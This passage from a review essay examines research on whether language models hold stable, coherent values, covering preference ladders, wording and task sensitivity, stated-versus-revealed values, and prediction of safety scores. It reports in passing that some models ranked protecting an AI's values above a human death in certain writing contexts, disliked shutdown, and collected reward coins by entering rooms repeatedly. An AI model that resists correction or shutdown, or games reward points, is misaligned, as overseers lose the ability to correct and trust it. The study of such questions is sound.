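The ladders might also be at fault. The checks on their order were demanding, since GPT-5.5 had to prefer the higher step in at least 95% of direct comparisons and recover the whole order from the seven steps shuffled. But when GPT-5.5 also judged whether each step changed only the intended feature, just nine of the 146 ladders clearly passed. Another 22 failed, and the 115 inconclusive ones stayed in the pool. For example, a full-time vet might improve the shelter but also make it sound expensive, so a lower win rate could be reasonable.

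Ajayi and colleagues have a good reply. When they asked the tested models to compare two steps of the same ladder directly, the models agreed with the intended order in 90.8% to 99.4% of trials. So a model is inconsistent by its own standard if it calls the fifth version better than the fourth but treats it as worse when comparing each with the library. There is also little sign that Opus did well because it had written the ladders, since GLM Hybrid without reasoning scored almost the same.

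The reply doesn't remove the problem entirely. When the descriptions of two shelters differ mainly in quality, the better one is easy to identify. Weighing a shelter against a library requires judging how much the difference matters, and a side effect such as higher costs may become important only in that comparison. To help with this, the researchers recommend a study in which people judge which steps are distinct improvements.

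Their results by topic need more caution. With reasoning, models passed on 89% of curves about life and species but only 39% about personal freedom and 43% about religion. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training text, which would explain why they do worse on contested topics. That may be right, but only four of the 100 ladders are about life and species, three about personal freedom and one about religion, so a single badly written ladder could account for the whole result on religion.

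The study has no human participants, so nobody knows whether people would pass. Ajayi and colleagues expect a coherent chooser to score close to 100%, but people's answers also vary with framing and from one occasion to another. If people scored 70% on the same ladders, several of these models would be about as coherent as we are. Wang and colleagues did not test people either.

### What follows if the choices don't fit

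Incoherent choices are strong evidence against a value only on some accounts. If a model often reversed its choices, that would count heavily against its having values in Zhang and colleagues' sense. Watson's and Anderson's accounts require less coherence, and on them someone can value both animals and books without having a fixed rate for trading one off against the other.

A chooser may also have no ranking of two options. Suppose the donor can't say whether the shelter or the library matters more, because they do such different kinds of good. Adding a slightly better kennel might not settle the question. If someone forces her to choose each time, she may pick the shelter before the improvement and the library after it. Her choices would fail the ladder test because her preferences have a gap, not because they contradict each other. Mazeika and colleagues include completeness, the absence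 of such gaps, in their definition of coherence, and forced choices make gaps hard to see.

Poor estimation can also produce incoherent answers. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models for numerical judgments about a described person's preferences, such as how much the person would pay for a flight, apartment or hotel. No single utility function could faithfully reproduce the answers. These were estimates of someone else's preferences, so they are weak evidence of what the models value, but they show that a model can be inconsistent about amounts even when it is given a particular person's preferences to describe.

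A model with a poor ladder score may still respond reliably to animal welfare. For example, it might nearly always choose the better of two animal shelters but choose inconsistently between shelters and libraries. Its preference for better shelters could be a value of limited scope, but the inconsistency makes it unsafe to infer from a fitted utility function how the model would divide a budget between shelters and libraries.

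Cycles have a practical cost, whatever one thinks about values. Suppose the donor lets her gift be managed by a model that prefers the food bank to the library, the library to the shelter and the shelter to the food bank. The model starts with the food bank and pays £1 each time to switch to the shelter, then to the library, then back to the food bank. The money is going to the food bank again, but only £497 is left.

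## Do the values survive a change of wording or task?

A town council has to decide whether to sell its playing field to a builder who would put 40 homes on it. A resident asks a model which option is better, and it recommends the homes because local families can't find anywhere to live. The next day she asks it for a Reddit post that takes a side, and the post argues for keeping the field. Either answer alone would have suggested that the model has a clear priority. Tests of coherence would probably miss the inconsistency because they mostly change the options and keep the task the same. To find it, researchers have to keep the options the same and change the wording, the answer format or the task.

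### Opposite verdicts in 2024

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) tested up to ten models on the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 statements such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents have to agree or disagree with each statement. When the prompt didn't press the models to pick an option, even the most compliant one gave unusable answers about a quarter of the time. Most earlier researchers had avoided this problem by forcing a choice.

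Röttger and colleagues also forced a choice, but they worded the opening question in ten ways, such as "What is your opinion" and "What is your view". GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements, and a small Mistral model on 14. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Some changes of wording moved the models' overall positions further than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test. The researchers advise making claims only about the particular settings tested.

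Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) reached a much more favourable conclusion in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* They used GPT-4 to write about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, then compared each model's answers across paraphrases, related questions, open and multiple-choice formats, and four languages. They also tested 165 people on paraphrases and related questions, and the large models were at least as consistent as the people were. Llama 3 was very consistent about women's rights and very inconsistent about euthanasia, and people's consistency varied by topic in a similar way.

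Part of the disagreement comes from the models tested. Röttger and colleagues ran their paraphrase test on GPT-3.5 and a model with 7 billion parameters, while Moore and colleagues' favourable verdict applies to models with at least 34 billion. Another part comes from the measure. Moore and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model assigns to the options, so a shift from 60% "yes" to 40% "yes" counts as small even though the most likely answer has flipped. A person can only answer yes or no, so a similar shift in a person's leaning can appear as a complete reversal. The comparison with people therefore somewhat favours the models. A model that assigned 50% to each option on every question would score as perfectly consistent without favouring anything. Moore and colleagues treat consistency as necessary but not sufficient for having a value.

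### What the format adds

A habit of picking whichever option comes first is a surface regularity, and researchers can detect it by swapping the options. Rating scales have a similar problem. Khan and colleagues gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They varied whether the scale ran from "not at all important" to "very important" or the reverse, and whether the models had to answer with a number or in words. These changes often moved the models' average answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. So a change in question format could make a model appear to have moved from one country's outlook to another's.

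In Röttger and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 statements when answering multiple choice but mostly disagreed with them when writing an opinion piece or blog post. Mistral did the same on 23 statements. Neither model switched from mostly disagreeing to mostly agreeing on any statement. Since the test includes statements from both sides of politics, a change in political outlook should shift answers in both directions. The one-way shift looks more like a style of answering, in which a model agrees with statements in multiple choice and argues against them in an essay.

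Psychologists call the tendency to agree with whatever a statement says *acquiescence*, and they can separate it from a person's position by asking about opposites. Let x be a model's agreement with "the town should keep the field" and x′ its agreement with "the town should not keep the field", both from −2 to 2. Then

position = (x − x′)/2

acquiescence = (x + x′)/2

If the model answers 2 and 1, its position is 0.5 and its acquiescence is 1.5. The first answer alone would look like strong support for the field.

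Offering a neutral option can itself affect a model's answers. In the test where GPT-4o's ranking of lives by country disappeared, the model answered "no preference" in 100% of comparisons. It may have been indifferent, but training could also have taught it to give "no preference" as a safe reply to sensitive questions.

Khan and colleagues also asked models to compare job applicants' letters in the role of a hiring manager, an applicant or a career coach. The role significantly changed the ratings on three of six cultural dimensions. The researchers call such changes of role trivial, but a coach and a manager could have different reasons for liking a letter. It is much less clear that an answer should stay the same when the task changes than when someone reverses a scale.

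### The same choice in five tasks

Mazeika and colleagues found that their fitted utilities survived changes in phrasing and capitalisation, and translation into seven languages. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested a larger change by varying the *deployment context*, the task a model is performing when it makes a choice. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Mistral Small 4, a Qwen3 model and two Llama models. Each model had to choose between two options while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. In a fifth context, called neutral, it saw only the question.

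The researchers named the task in a line before the options and told the model in a line after them to reason within that task. The model could write a few hundred words before answering A or B. The researchers presented every pair of options in both orders and collected more than 1.2 million decisions.

In one experiment, five models compared 15 countries on six questions. Four were matters of taste, such as which country has better vibes, and two were factual, such as which has a higher life expectancy. Each model's choices on each question were compared across ten pairs of contexts, for 300 comparisons in total. The choices differed significantly in 111 of these (37%), compared with about 15 expected by chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the task, with significant differences in 33 of its 60 comparisons, and the smaller Llama was the least, with 15.

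For the larger Llama model, Trhlik and colleagues also measured the effect of rewording the question and of changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are.

| What changed | Comparisons with a significant shift | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The task | 22 of 60 | 37% |
| The wording | 3 of 30 | 10% |
| The temperature | 8 of 150 | 5% |

The task clearly mattered more than the temperature. The evidence that it also mattered more than the wording is weaker, because it comes from one model and only 30 comparisons for wording. Even a significant difference can be small. The average gap in rank between countries of the Global North and South moved by only 0.4 places across contexts on the factual questions, and by 1.9 places on matters of taste. But the direction was the same for every model. Relative to its own average, each ranked the South higher in video scripts and the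 North higher in the neutral context. Noise would be unlikely to produce that agreement among models from three countries.

### Stable order, unstable prices

The other experiment used 50 outcomes, including deaths averted, sums of money, rescued animals and changes to the model itself. The researchers fitted separate utilities for each context. The overall order was stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. Rankings of human lives and of animals were less stable than rankings of world events, which include extremes such as nuclear war. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing the death of one person from a given world region, for six of the seven regions tested. It did so for two regions when writing a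 video script, and for none in the other three contexts.

Trhlik and colleagues then measured how much one outcome was worth in terms of another. They fixed "no change" at zero, divided the utility of outcome A by that of outcome B in each of the five contexts, and compared the results:

shift = largest ratio / smallest ratio

For the median pair of outcomes, the shift averaged 2.47 across the five models, ranging from 1.69 for the smaller Llama to 3.68 for Claude. If a model writing a news article treated preventing a death as worth 1.5 times as much as gaining a million dollars, a 2.47-fold shift would mean the ratio could be about 3.7 in some other context.

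This measure somewhat exaggerates the typical change. It divides the largest of five estimates by the smallest, so noise pushes it above 1 even if the task has no effect. If five repeats of the same task gave ratios of 1.8, 2.1, 2.0, 2.4 and 1.7, the shift would be 2.4/1.7, or about 1.4. Ratios also become very large when outcome B has a utility close to zero. The average shift between pairs of contexts, 1.55, is a better guide to how much a change of task matters. It is still large enough to matter when using a fitted exchange rate to predict a decision.

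### Whose choice it is

The resident's Reddit post may reflect the model's expectations of Reddit posts rather than its own preferences. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate a changed preference from a changed guess about what the user wants. They chose tasks over personas because assigning a task doesn't require the model to be someone else. But a video script is written in the first person for the user to read aloud, so the model is still writing in the user's voice. A value can shape the text without being the model's own, as with the prayers Claude writes on request.

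After the model has written the post, the resident could check this by asking which option it would recommend to the council. If it recommends the homes again, the post was probably ghostwriting.

Even given this objection, the neutral context isn't the place to find a model's real preferences. The models' reasoning there was formal and hedged, more like a school essay than a Reddit post, and in the utility experiment only the Reddit context differed more from the others. A bare question with two options is also an unusual task.

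Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, found much more stability when the user's stated country changed but the task stayed the same. The study took 55 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values, and rewrote them as requests for advice from Claude Sonnet 4. A question about homosexuality, for example, became a message from a father whose son had just come out. Pourdavood then added a sentence saying that the user was writing from one of 12 countries. The average effect on the position behind the advice was 0.108 standard deviations, below the 0.2 that researchers conventionally call small.

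The survey questions came with an instruction to choose the option that best represented Claude's view. Removing the instruction raised refusals from 15% to 44% but had much less effect on the answers Claude gave. On the 33 questions Claude answered both with and without the instruction, the two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.98.

Claude's answers changed more than any other model's in one study and barely changed in the other. The studies used different model versions and questions, so they are only loosely comparable. Both results could still be explained if a model sticks to its own position when it gives advice but not when it writes for someone else. Anthropic's finding that Claude's warmth varies with language is compatible with this, since a model can change its tone without changing its advice.

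### A value core in 106 models

Zhang and colleagues give the most ambitious argument that something stable underlies the variation in models' answers. They describe *swing*, the way answers change when questions are repeated or slightly reworded, and *rigidity*, the tendency to return to particular positions despite attempts at correction. Apart from the emoji test, their evidence comes from the World Values Survey.

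The 106 models answered 242 survey questions in each of 625 invented situations, which combined four kinds of pressure (economic conditions, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy) at five levels each. A model's score on each of the ten Schwartz values is the sum of its average answers to the questions that support the value, minus the sum of its average answers to the questions that oppose it. Each average is calculated from the probabilities of the possible answers. About 95,000 people from the survey were scored on the same ten values.

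Pressure from social norms significantly changed eight of the ten values, and pressure from hierarchy changed six. Power, stimulation and hedonism changed most, while universalism and benevolence hardly changed. Overall, though, the leading models formed compact groups at or beyond the edge of the human range. Nine of the 12 closed models listed in the paper were closest to the rarest of five human types, which scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models converge on a narrow core of values unlike that of any human population.

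The model's spread may look "narrow" partly because the comparison is between one model across situations and many people within a country. One person who answered the survey 625 times would probably also vary less than a whole country. The scoring also averages the model's answers to each question, which removes the randomness in its choices. A model that answered 1 half the time and 5 half the time would always score 3, whereas each person in the survey gave a single answer, so any randomness in it was not averaged out.

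The models also do not all share one core. Gemini 2.5 Pro is 1.505 from the human average, and Doubao 1.5, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, is 0.536 from it. The two models must therefore be at least 0.97 apart, compared with the paper's average distance of 0.527 between people. There is better evidence that each model has a typical position, and GPT models largely share theirs.

### Could the core be an answering style?

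A shared style could put models in the same place without any shared values. Suppose every model leans slightly towards agreement, so that each answer rises by an amount a. If n₊ questions have a weight of +1 for some value and n₋ have a weight of −1, the total for that value changes by

a × (n₊ − n₋)

Acquiescence, the habit of agreeing regardless of content, has no net effect on the total when positively and negatively worded questions are equally common. With 30 positive questions, 10 negative ones and a shift of 0.1 per question, the total rises by 2 for every model with the same habit. Researchers could test whether this produces the core by reversing the wording of half the questions. If the core stayed the same, acquiescence would not explain it.

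Other response styles, such as a preference for extreme answers, would need other tests. In Pourdavood's study, Claude often chose the end of a scale, and on 31 of 47 questions its answer lay outside the range of the averages for 90 countries. Pourdavood concludes that no human population holds these positions. But a country's average can reach 10 only if everybody answers 10, so a score of 10 can lie outside the range of averages even though plenty of individuals give it. A tendency to agree can't be the cause, because Claude gave 10 for whether homosexuality is justifiable and 1 for the death penalty. A preference for extreme answers could still have turned moderate support into the maximum score. A researcher could test this with a series of cases in which the argument for a high score gets gradually weaker. A model that weighs the argument should move gradually down the scale, while one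 that favors extreme answers should jump from one end to the other.

Social desirability is harder to rule out. A model that says whatever most people would approve of will endorse kindness in every situation, and universalism and benevolence were the values that changed least. Such a model would look much the same as one that values kindness, except in situations where the kind action isn't the one most people would approve of.

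Zhang and colleagues fixed Schwartz's ten dimensions in advance, so their study can show whether a model's scores stay in one region of that space, but not whether the model organises its answers in some other way. They acknowledge that scales designed for people may miss features of models that people don't have.

The study itself also contains some evidence against rigidity. For two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B, a prompt alone shifted most of the ten values. One prompt raised Qwen's score for power from 0.44 to 0.85. For values like this, the "core" looks like a default that a prompt can override.

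### Splitting the variation

People arguing about whether models are stable often confuse several kinds of variation. In a hypothetical experiment that separates them, two models each give advice about the playing field twice and write a Reddit post about it twice. A researcher scores each text from 0 to 10 for how strongly it favours keeping the field.

| | Advice, run 1 | Advice, run 2 | Post, run 1 | Post, run 2 | Average |
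|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Model B | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

The average for advice is 6, the average for posts is 4 and the overall average is 5. Each score then has five parts:

score = overall average + model + task + combination of model and task + noise

Model A averages 1 point above the overall average of 5 and model B 1 point below, so across the eight runs the model contributes 8 × 1² = 8 to the total of squared differences. The task also contributes 8. Together, these two effects would put model A's advice average at 5 + 1 + 1 = 7, but it is actually 9. The extra 2 points come from the combination of model and task. The other three combinations also differ by 2 points from what the separate effects predict, so the combination contributes 8 × 2² = 32. Each run differs from the average of its pair by 1, which adds 8 for noise. Of the total of 56, the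 combination accounts for 57%, and the model, task and noise account for 14% each.

Model A favours the field more in its advice but not in its posts. Someone who saw only the last column would miss this and conclude simply that model A favours the field more. A study with real data would also subtract from each difference the amount expected from noise alone.

Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, made a split of this kind between question formats instead of tasks. Hung asked eight models about 15 outcomes concerning their own situation, such as shutdown, repetitive work and human oversight. The five formats included a choice between two outcomes, a game in which points come with a rising penalty, and a direct question about exchange rates. Three models, including Claude, gave too few usable answers for the main analysis.

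| Source of variation in the scores | Share |
|---|---|
| Outcomes that all five models ranked higher or lower in every format | 17.9% |
| A model's own ranking of the outcomes, in every format | 2.7% |
| Effects of the format on the ranking, shared by all models | 29.7% |
| Effects of the format on one model's ranking | 18.6% |
| Differences between repeats | 31.1% |

Hung compares the 2.7% with the 18.6% and concludes that 87.6% of the differences between models depends on the format. Human oversight was the only one of the 15 outcomes where these differences met the usual reliability standard of 0.80.

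That figure measures differences between models. If all five dislike shutdown in every format, that shared dislike counts toward the 17.9%. For a single model's preferences, the stable part is 17.9% plus 2.7%, or 20.6%, while 48.3% depends on the format. The stable share is larger than the headline figure suggests, but still not good.

Not all the variation between formats is error, either. According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), researchers can treat different prompts as repeats of one measurement only if they all measure the same thing. Hung's formats may not meet that condition, because whether a model would rather avoid shutdown or repetitive work is a different question from how many points it would give up to avoid either. The rankings from forced choices and from the points games were nearly unrelated or slightly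 opposed, which could mean that the formats are unreliable or that they measure different things.

### The person and the situation

Psychologists had a long argument about the same problem in people, known as the person–situation debate. It began after Walter Mischel's *Personality and Assessment* (1968) questioned how well broad traits such as honesty predict what somebody will do. If a child cheats in a test but never lies to her friends, "fairly honest" describes neither kind of behaviour.

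Seymour Epstein replied that single actions are a poor test. *Change is Hard* (2026) recounts his finding that people's behavior looks much more consistent when researchers average it over many occasions.

The formula for Cronbach's alpha applies here too, with occasions in place of values. If two occasions have a correlation of 0.2, one occasion has a reliability of only 0.2, but the average of 20 has a reliability of 0.83. A model's average across many tasks could be just as reliable, but the resident still wouldn't know what to expect from a Reddit post.

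Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, suggested instead that the variation is part of the personality. Situations bring out different goals, expectations and feelings in different people, so each person has a stable profile of the form "if A, then she does X, but if B, then she does Y". For example, one woman talks freely with friends and says little in meetings, while another does the opposite. They may talk equally often on average, but anyone who knows both can tell them apart.

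In the invented table, such a profile would appear in the combination of model and task. The human equivalent, the combination of person and situation, accounts for a substantial part of how people's behaviour varies. *Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation* reviews research on five broad personality traits in which stable differences between people accounted for about 12% of the variation in one study and 20% in another, and the combination of person and situation accounted for about as much in each.

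People's writing varies even more. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) measured 26 psychological features, including values, in Reddit users' texts and found that 72–74% of the variation was between texts by the same person. However, *Personas Are Not People* (2026) notes that this figure includes measurement noise. The Reddit study argues that noise can't be the main cause because the share was similar for all 26 features, but the share would also be similar if all 26 measurements were equally noisy.

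These findings undermine the argument that a model has no values because its answers change with the task. People write differently to a friend and to a newspaper, and we don't conclude from this that they lack values. But the findings don't justify dismissing every inconsistency. Röttger and colleagues note that question wording affects people too, but they judge the instability in models to be much more extreme. An if-then profile that depends on whether the question contains the word *view* would also be a strange thing to count as part of anyone's character.

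### Telling a pattern from drift

*Personas Are Not People* writes behaviour as

Y = τ + s(X) + ε

where τ is a stable level, s(X) is the response to situation X, and ε is noise. An if-then profile belongs to s(X), so it should reappear when a researcher measures it again. The table gives invented scores for how strongly two models favour the playing field in five tasks, measured in two different weeks with fresh wording.

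| | News | Reddit | School | Video | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C, week 1 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Model C, week 2 | 7 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| Model D, week 1 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Model D, week 2 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 7 |

Both models average 5 in both weeks. Model C's two profiles have a correlation of 0.97, so its answers vary from task to task in nearly the same way each week. Model D's have a correlation of 0, so its answers drift, and the first week's scores don't help predict how it will treat a particular task in the second. *Stick to your Role!* (2024) proposes comparing models by their stability across contexts, as well as by their size and knowledge. In the study, models answered a questionnaire based on Schwartz's values after conversations on different topics.

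A stable profile can still reflect only a surface feature of the prompt, such as the order of the options. For example, a model that picks the homes whenever they come first is following a reliable rule. Trhlik and colleagues are right that the shifts they found have a structure. This counts against drift, but it doesn't show that the structure has anything to do with values.

A pattern is principled only if the difference between the situations is relevant to the thing valued. A model might favour the field when the town has no other park and the homes when it has three others. Someone who cares about green space and housing would do the same, because the field matters more when it is the only park. Switching according to whether the answer appears on Reddit or in a newspaper would not be principled, because where it appears doesn't affect how much children need somewhere to play.

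As with the safety warnings, a researcher can separate the two by varying both the facts and the format. If the model's choice changes with the number of parks in both news articles and Reddit posts, its apparent inconsistency was a response to reasons. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* changed the kind of text but kept the lives, animals and money the same, so a rule such as "in a school essay, protecting an AI's values outranks a death" is hard to defend as part of valuing life. The rule could express a different principle, such as writing what the intended reader expects, but that would be a value about helping users.

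Any rule proposed as a value has to predict the model's answers before they are collected. Five tasks with two options each allow 2⁵ = 32 patterns of choice, and a list of five if-then clauses, one per task, can be written afterwards to fit any of them, even a pattern produced by coin flips. "It favours the field when the town has no other park" is a better rule because it is short and could easily turn out to be false.

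## Do the values found in one setting predict behaviour in another?

If a rule describes a model's value, it should also predict what the model does in cases that weren't used to find the rule. Suppose a father asks a model whether he should read his daughter's diary, and the model tells him to leave it shut and talk to her. It gives similar advice about phones, letters and search histories, so "it favours people's privacy" is a short rule that fits all its answers. If an employer later has the model summarise staff emails for a manager, and one email mentions a colleague's diagnosis, a model that values privacy should leave the diagnosis out.

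A correct prediction isn't enough to establish predictive validity, however. If 80% of models omit the diagnosis just because summaries are short, anyone can be right 80% of the time by predicting an omission for every model. A privacy score has to do better than that:

gain = (accuracy with the score − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If the score raises accuracy from 80% to 90%, it removes half of the errors and the gain is 0.5. If accuracy rises only to 81%, the gain is 0.05, and the supposed value adds almost nothing to what we can predict from the task alone. For a fair comparison, the baseline should also include anything else that might predict the answer, such as the model's style or how often it refuses requests.

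### What models say and what they choose

The easiest prediction to test is whether a model's stated values match its choices. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) combined 56 values from Schwartz's work with 12 countries and 11 topics, such as health and religion, to make 7,392 cases. In one task, seven models stated how far they agreed with a value, given the country and topic. In the other, they chose between two short descriptions of behaviour, one that expressed the value and one that rejected it.

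Shen and colleagues report substantial gaps between the two tasks. Their main measure is the F1 score:

F1 = 2b / (2b + m)

Here b is the number of cases in which the model rejects the value in both tasks, and m is the number of mismatches. GPT-4o-mini had the highest average score, 0.56, and GPT-3.5 the lowest, 0.18. But the formula leaves out the cases in which a model accepts the value in both tasks, which are the great majority. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that this imbalance lowers the F1 scores. Statements and choices conflicted in only 14% to 19% of cases.

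The models accept most values anyway, which makes the low rate of conflict less impressive. The published scores and mismatches allow an approximate comparison with a crude rule that ignores the model's statements and always predicts the description that expresses the value.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Choices that the model's statements predict correctly | 85% | 81% |
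| Choices that the crude rule predicts correctly | about 84% | about 97% |

GPT-4o-mini's statements therefore predict its choices no better than the crude rule does, and GPT-3.5's do much worse. GPT-4o-mini's choices are still related to its statements. It chose the rejecting description about half the time for values it had rejected in its statements, and about 7% of the time for values it had accepted.

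Some of the mismatches may not be real conflicts. One model agreed with loyalty in the context of American religion, but chose a description of someone who criticises members of their religious group instead of "showing unwavering support for them in every instance". Many loyal people would make the same choice. The models also chose between descriptions of what a person might do, so the study doesn't show what a model does when it has a task of its own.

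In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models 3,000 dilemmas in which they take the role of an AI that has to act. The study is top-down because its 16 values, including privacy, care and truthfulness, come from principles that Anthropic and OpenAI have published. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the dilemmas and named the values behind each option. In one dilemma, an AI discovers that another AI has manipulated its test results, but shutting that AI down would halt trials that are helping terminally ill patients. Each choice counts as a win for the values behind the chosen option, and the researchers use these wins to calculate an Elo rating for each value, as in chess.

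When the researchers asked directly which of two values mattered more, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both ranked privacy 14th out of 16, but their choices in the dilemmas ranked it first. The correlation between the stated and revealed rankings was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude. With only 16 values, correlations this small are compatible with no relationship, so the stated rankings didn't help predict the models' choices, even in reverse. Adding definitions of the values to the questions hardly changed the answers, so a simple misunderstanding of the words is unlikely to explain the mismatch.

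The revealed rankings were fairly consistent across contexts such as healthcare. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.76 for Claude and 0.69 for GPT-4o across five contexts. The rankings were less consistent when the affected party changed. Averaged over ten models, privacy ranked 5.9 places higher when the choice affected a human than when it affected another AI. This difference may be reasonable, since it isn't clear what privacy would mean for an AI, but it limits what a single privacy score can predict.

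### When a preference has a price

A model gives up nothing when it chooses between two written options. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, instead let three Claude models explore a simulated building and read letters. They first asked each model 300 times what it would like to talk about. Consciousness came up about 80 times in Sonnet 4's 100 answers to one of the questions. They then filled one room with 20 letters on the model's favourite topics. The other three rooms contained coding problems, repetitive tasks, and letters that criticised or belittled the model.

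In some sessions, the models could read whatever they liked. In others, the researchers introduced coins after the fourth letter. They either gave the model 200 coins and charged it 20 to enter the favourite room and 2 to enter the critical one, or paid it 2 coins for entering the favourite room and 20 for the critical one. The table shows how many favourite and critical letters each model read, averaged over ten sessions.

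| Model | Free choice | Favourite room costs more | Critical room pays more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 4.6 favourite, 2.0 critical | 6.0 favourite, 4.0 critical | 3.6 favourite, 3.3 critical |
| Sonnet 4 | 9.8 favourite, 2.3 critical | 3.8 favourite, 3.6 critical | 2.5 favourite, 4.6 critical |
| Sonnet 3.7 | about 2.6 favourite, 2.4 critical | 3.3 favourite, 2.8 critical | 2.3 favourite, 5.8 critical |

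The stated interests of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 predicted what they read when they were free to choose. Sonnet 3.7's didn't, because it spread its reading almost evenly over the four rooms. Sonnet 4's strong preference nearly vanished when its favourite room cost more and reversed when the critical room paid more. Opus 4's preference survived both changes, although its lead in the test with rewards was too small to mean much after ten sessions.

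The coins make it uncertain whether Sonnet 4 had only a weak preference. The researchers never told the models what the coins were for. A visitor who had paid once could stay and read every letter in the room, so 200 coins were far more than enough, but Sonnet 4 did not understand this. The models also earned coins for entering rooms rather than for reading, and in several sessions a model went in and out of the critical room just to collect them. The changes in reading may therefore reflect poor arithmetic, or a habit of collecting points, as much as the strength of a preference. The test would be more informative if the coins bought something that the model had chosen in other experiments.

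An interest in consciousness is also closer to a taste than to a value. But researchers could use the same design to test whether a model values privacy. They could offer the model that summarises emails a higher score for a fuller summary, and see whether it still leaves out the diagnosis.

### Predicting which models are safer

Chiu and colleagues also tested whether the value ratings predict behaviour on HarmBench, which measures whether people can get a model to help with things like cybercrime and biological weapons. The dilemmas did not cover these topics. For 28 models, they correlated the rating of each value with the HarmBench score, where a higher score means a safer model. Six of the 16 correlations were statistically significant.

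| Value | Correlation with safety |
|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.51 |
| Truthfulness | 0.43 |
| Respect | 0.40 |
| Care | −0.48 |
| Learning | −0.49 |
| Sustainability | −0.55 |

Sixteen tests at the usual 5% level would produce about one significant result by chance, so the six found here are probably more than luck. But with a strict correction for running 16 tests, only sustainability would have remained significant. Several of the 28 models also come from the same families, so they amount to fewer than 28 independent cases.

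A general preference for caution could explain much of this more simply than 16 separate values. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the dilemmas from questions about risky AI behaviour, so many offer one cautious option and one bold one. If privacy and truthfulness mostly support the cautious option, and creativity and learning the bold one, a model that always takes the cautious option will seem to value privacy and truthfulness. It will probably also refuse harmful requests. A researcher could check this with dilemmas in which protecting someone's privacy is the risky choice, such as hiding a dissident's messages from the government that operates the AI. If the model still protects privacy, caution can't be the whole explanation.

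Ye and colleagues tested whether their five factors predict safety better than Schwartz's values do. They gave each model a safety score s, computed as a weighted sum of its scores on the factors, and predicted which of two models was safer with

P(model i is safer than model j) = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + exp(sⱼ))

The researchers fitted the weights to part of the data and tested the predictions on the rest. Social responsibility, rule-following and rationality counted towards safety, while risk-taking and self-competence counted against it. Accuracy was 87% for the five factors, with a spread of 9 points between different ways of dividing the data. It was 81% for Schwartz's four broad groups, with a spread of 15 points, and 74% for his ten types, with a spread of 16, so the ranges overlap a great deal.

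The experiment follows the design of an earlier paper, *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (2024), which used 17 models. These form 136 pairs, but each model appears in 16 of them, so one unusual model can affect many predictions. With so few models, a longer list of values also makes it easier to fit chance patterns in the data. In the earlier paper, the best single list of values reached 86% accuracy, but combining it with three others lowered accuracy to 73%. This could partly explain why Schwartz's ten types did worse than his four groups, even though the ten contain more detail.

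A more serious problem is that the researchers measured the models' values from their answers to prompts from the same safety benchmark that supplied the safety scores. Suppose a user asks how to break into a neighbour's email and the model refuses because that would be illegal. The scoring model can score the refusal as rule-following, and the benchmark can rate the same kind of refusal as safe. The value score then partly describes the behaviour it is supposed to predict.

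This also complicates the earlier paper's comparison of methods. Values from questionnaires correctly predicted which model was safer 56.7% of the time, little better than chance, while values from the models' free text did so 85.6% of the time. Free text may well be more informative, but it also had an advantage because the models wrote it in response to the benchmark's own prompts. To separate the two explanations, researchers could measure values only from ordinary advice, such as answers to the father's question about the diary, and compare the predictions with those based on a model's size and refusal rate.

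### Turning discovered values into tests

A list of values found in a model's own text can also supply new test cases, because any two values on it may conflict. Huang and colleagues' 3,307 labels form nearly 5.5 million pairs. *Stress-testing model specs* (2025) builds value conflicts from a discovered list. These tests can include conflicts that Schwartz's ten types would miss, such as one between thoroughness and a patient's right not to know.

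Predictions across settings could also test how values are grouped. If "patient autonomy" and "learner autonomy" belong together because the model treats them alike, then how often it puts patient autonomy ahead of thoroughness should help predict how often it does the same for learner autonomy. If it doesn't, the two labels may have only a word in common. A taxonomy that passed many such tests would capture patterns in the model's behaviour as well as organise labels, whichever clustering method produced it.

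Chen and colleagues came close to a test of this kind, although their values came from people's dilemmas rather than from a model's text. For each pair of their four headings, they calculated how often a model chose the option behind one heading when the other was the alternative. They then averaged each heading's three results:

Rᵢ = (Rᵢⱼ + Rᵢₖ + Rᵢₗ) / 3

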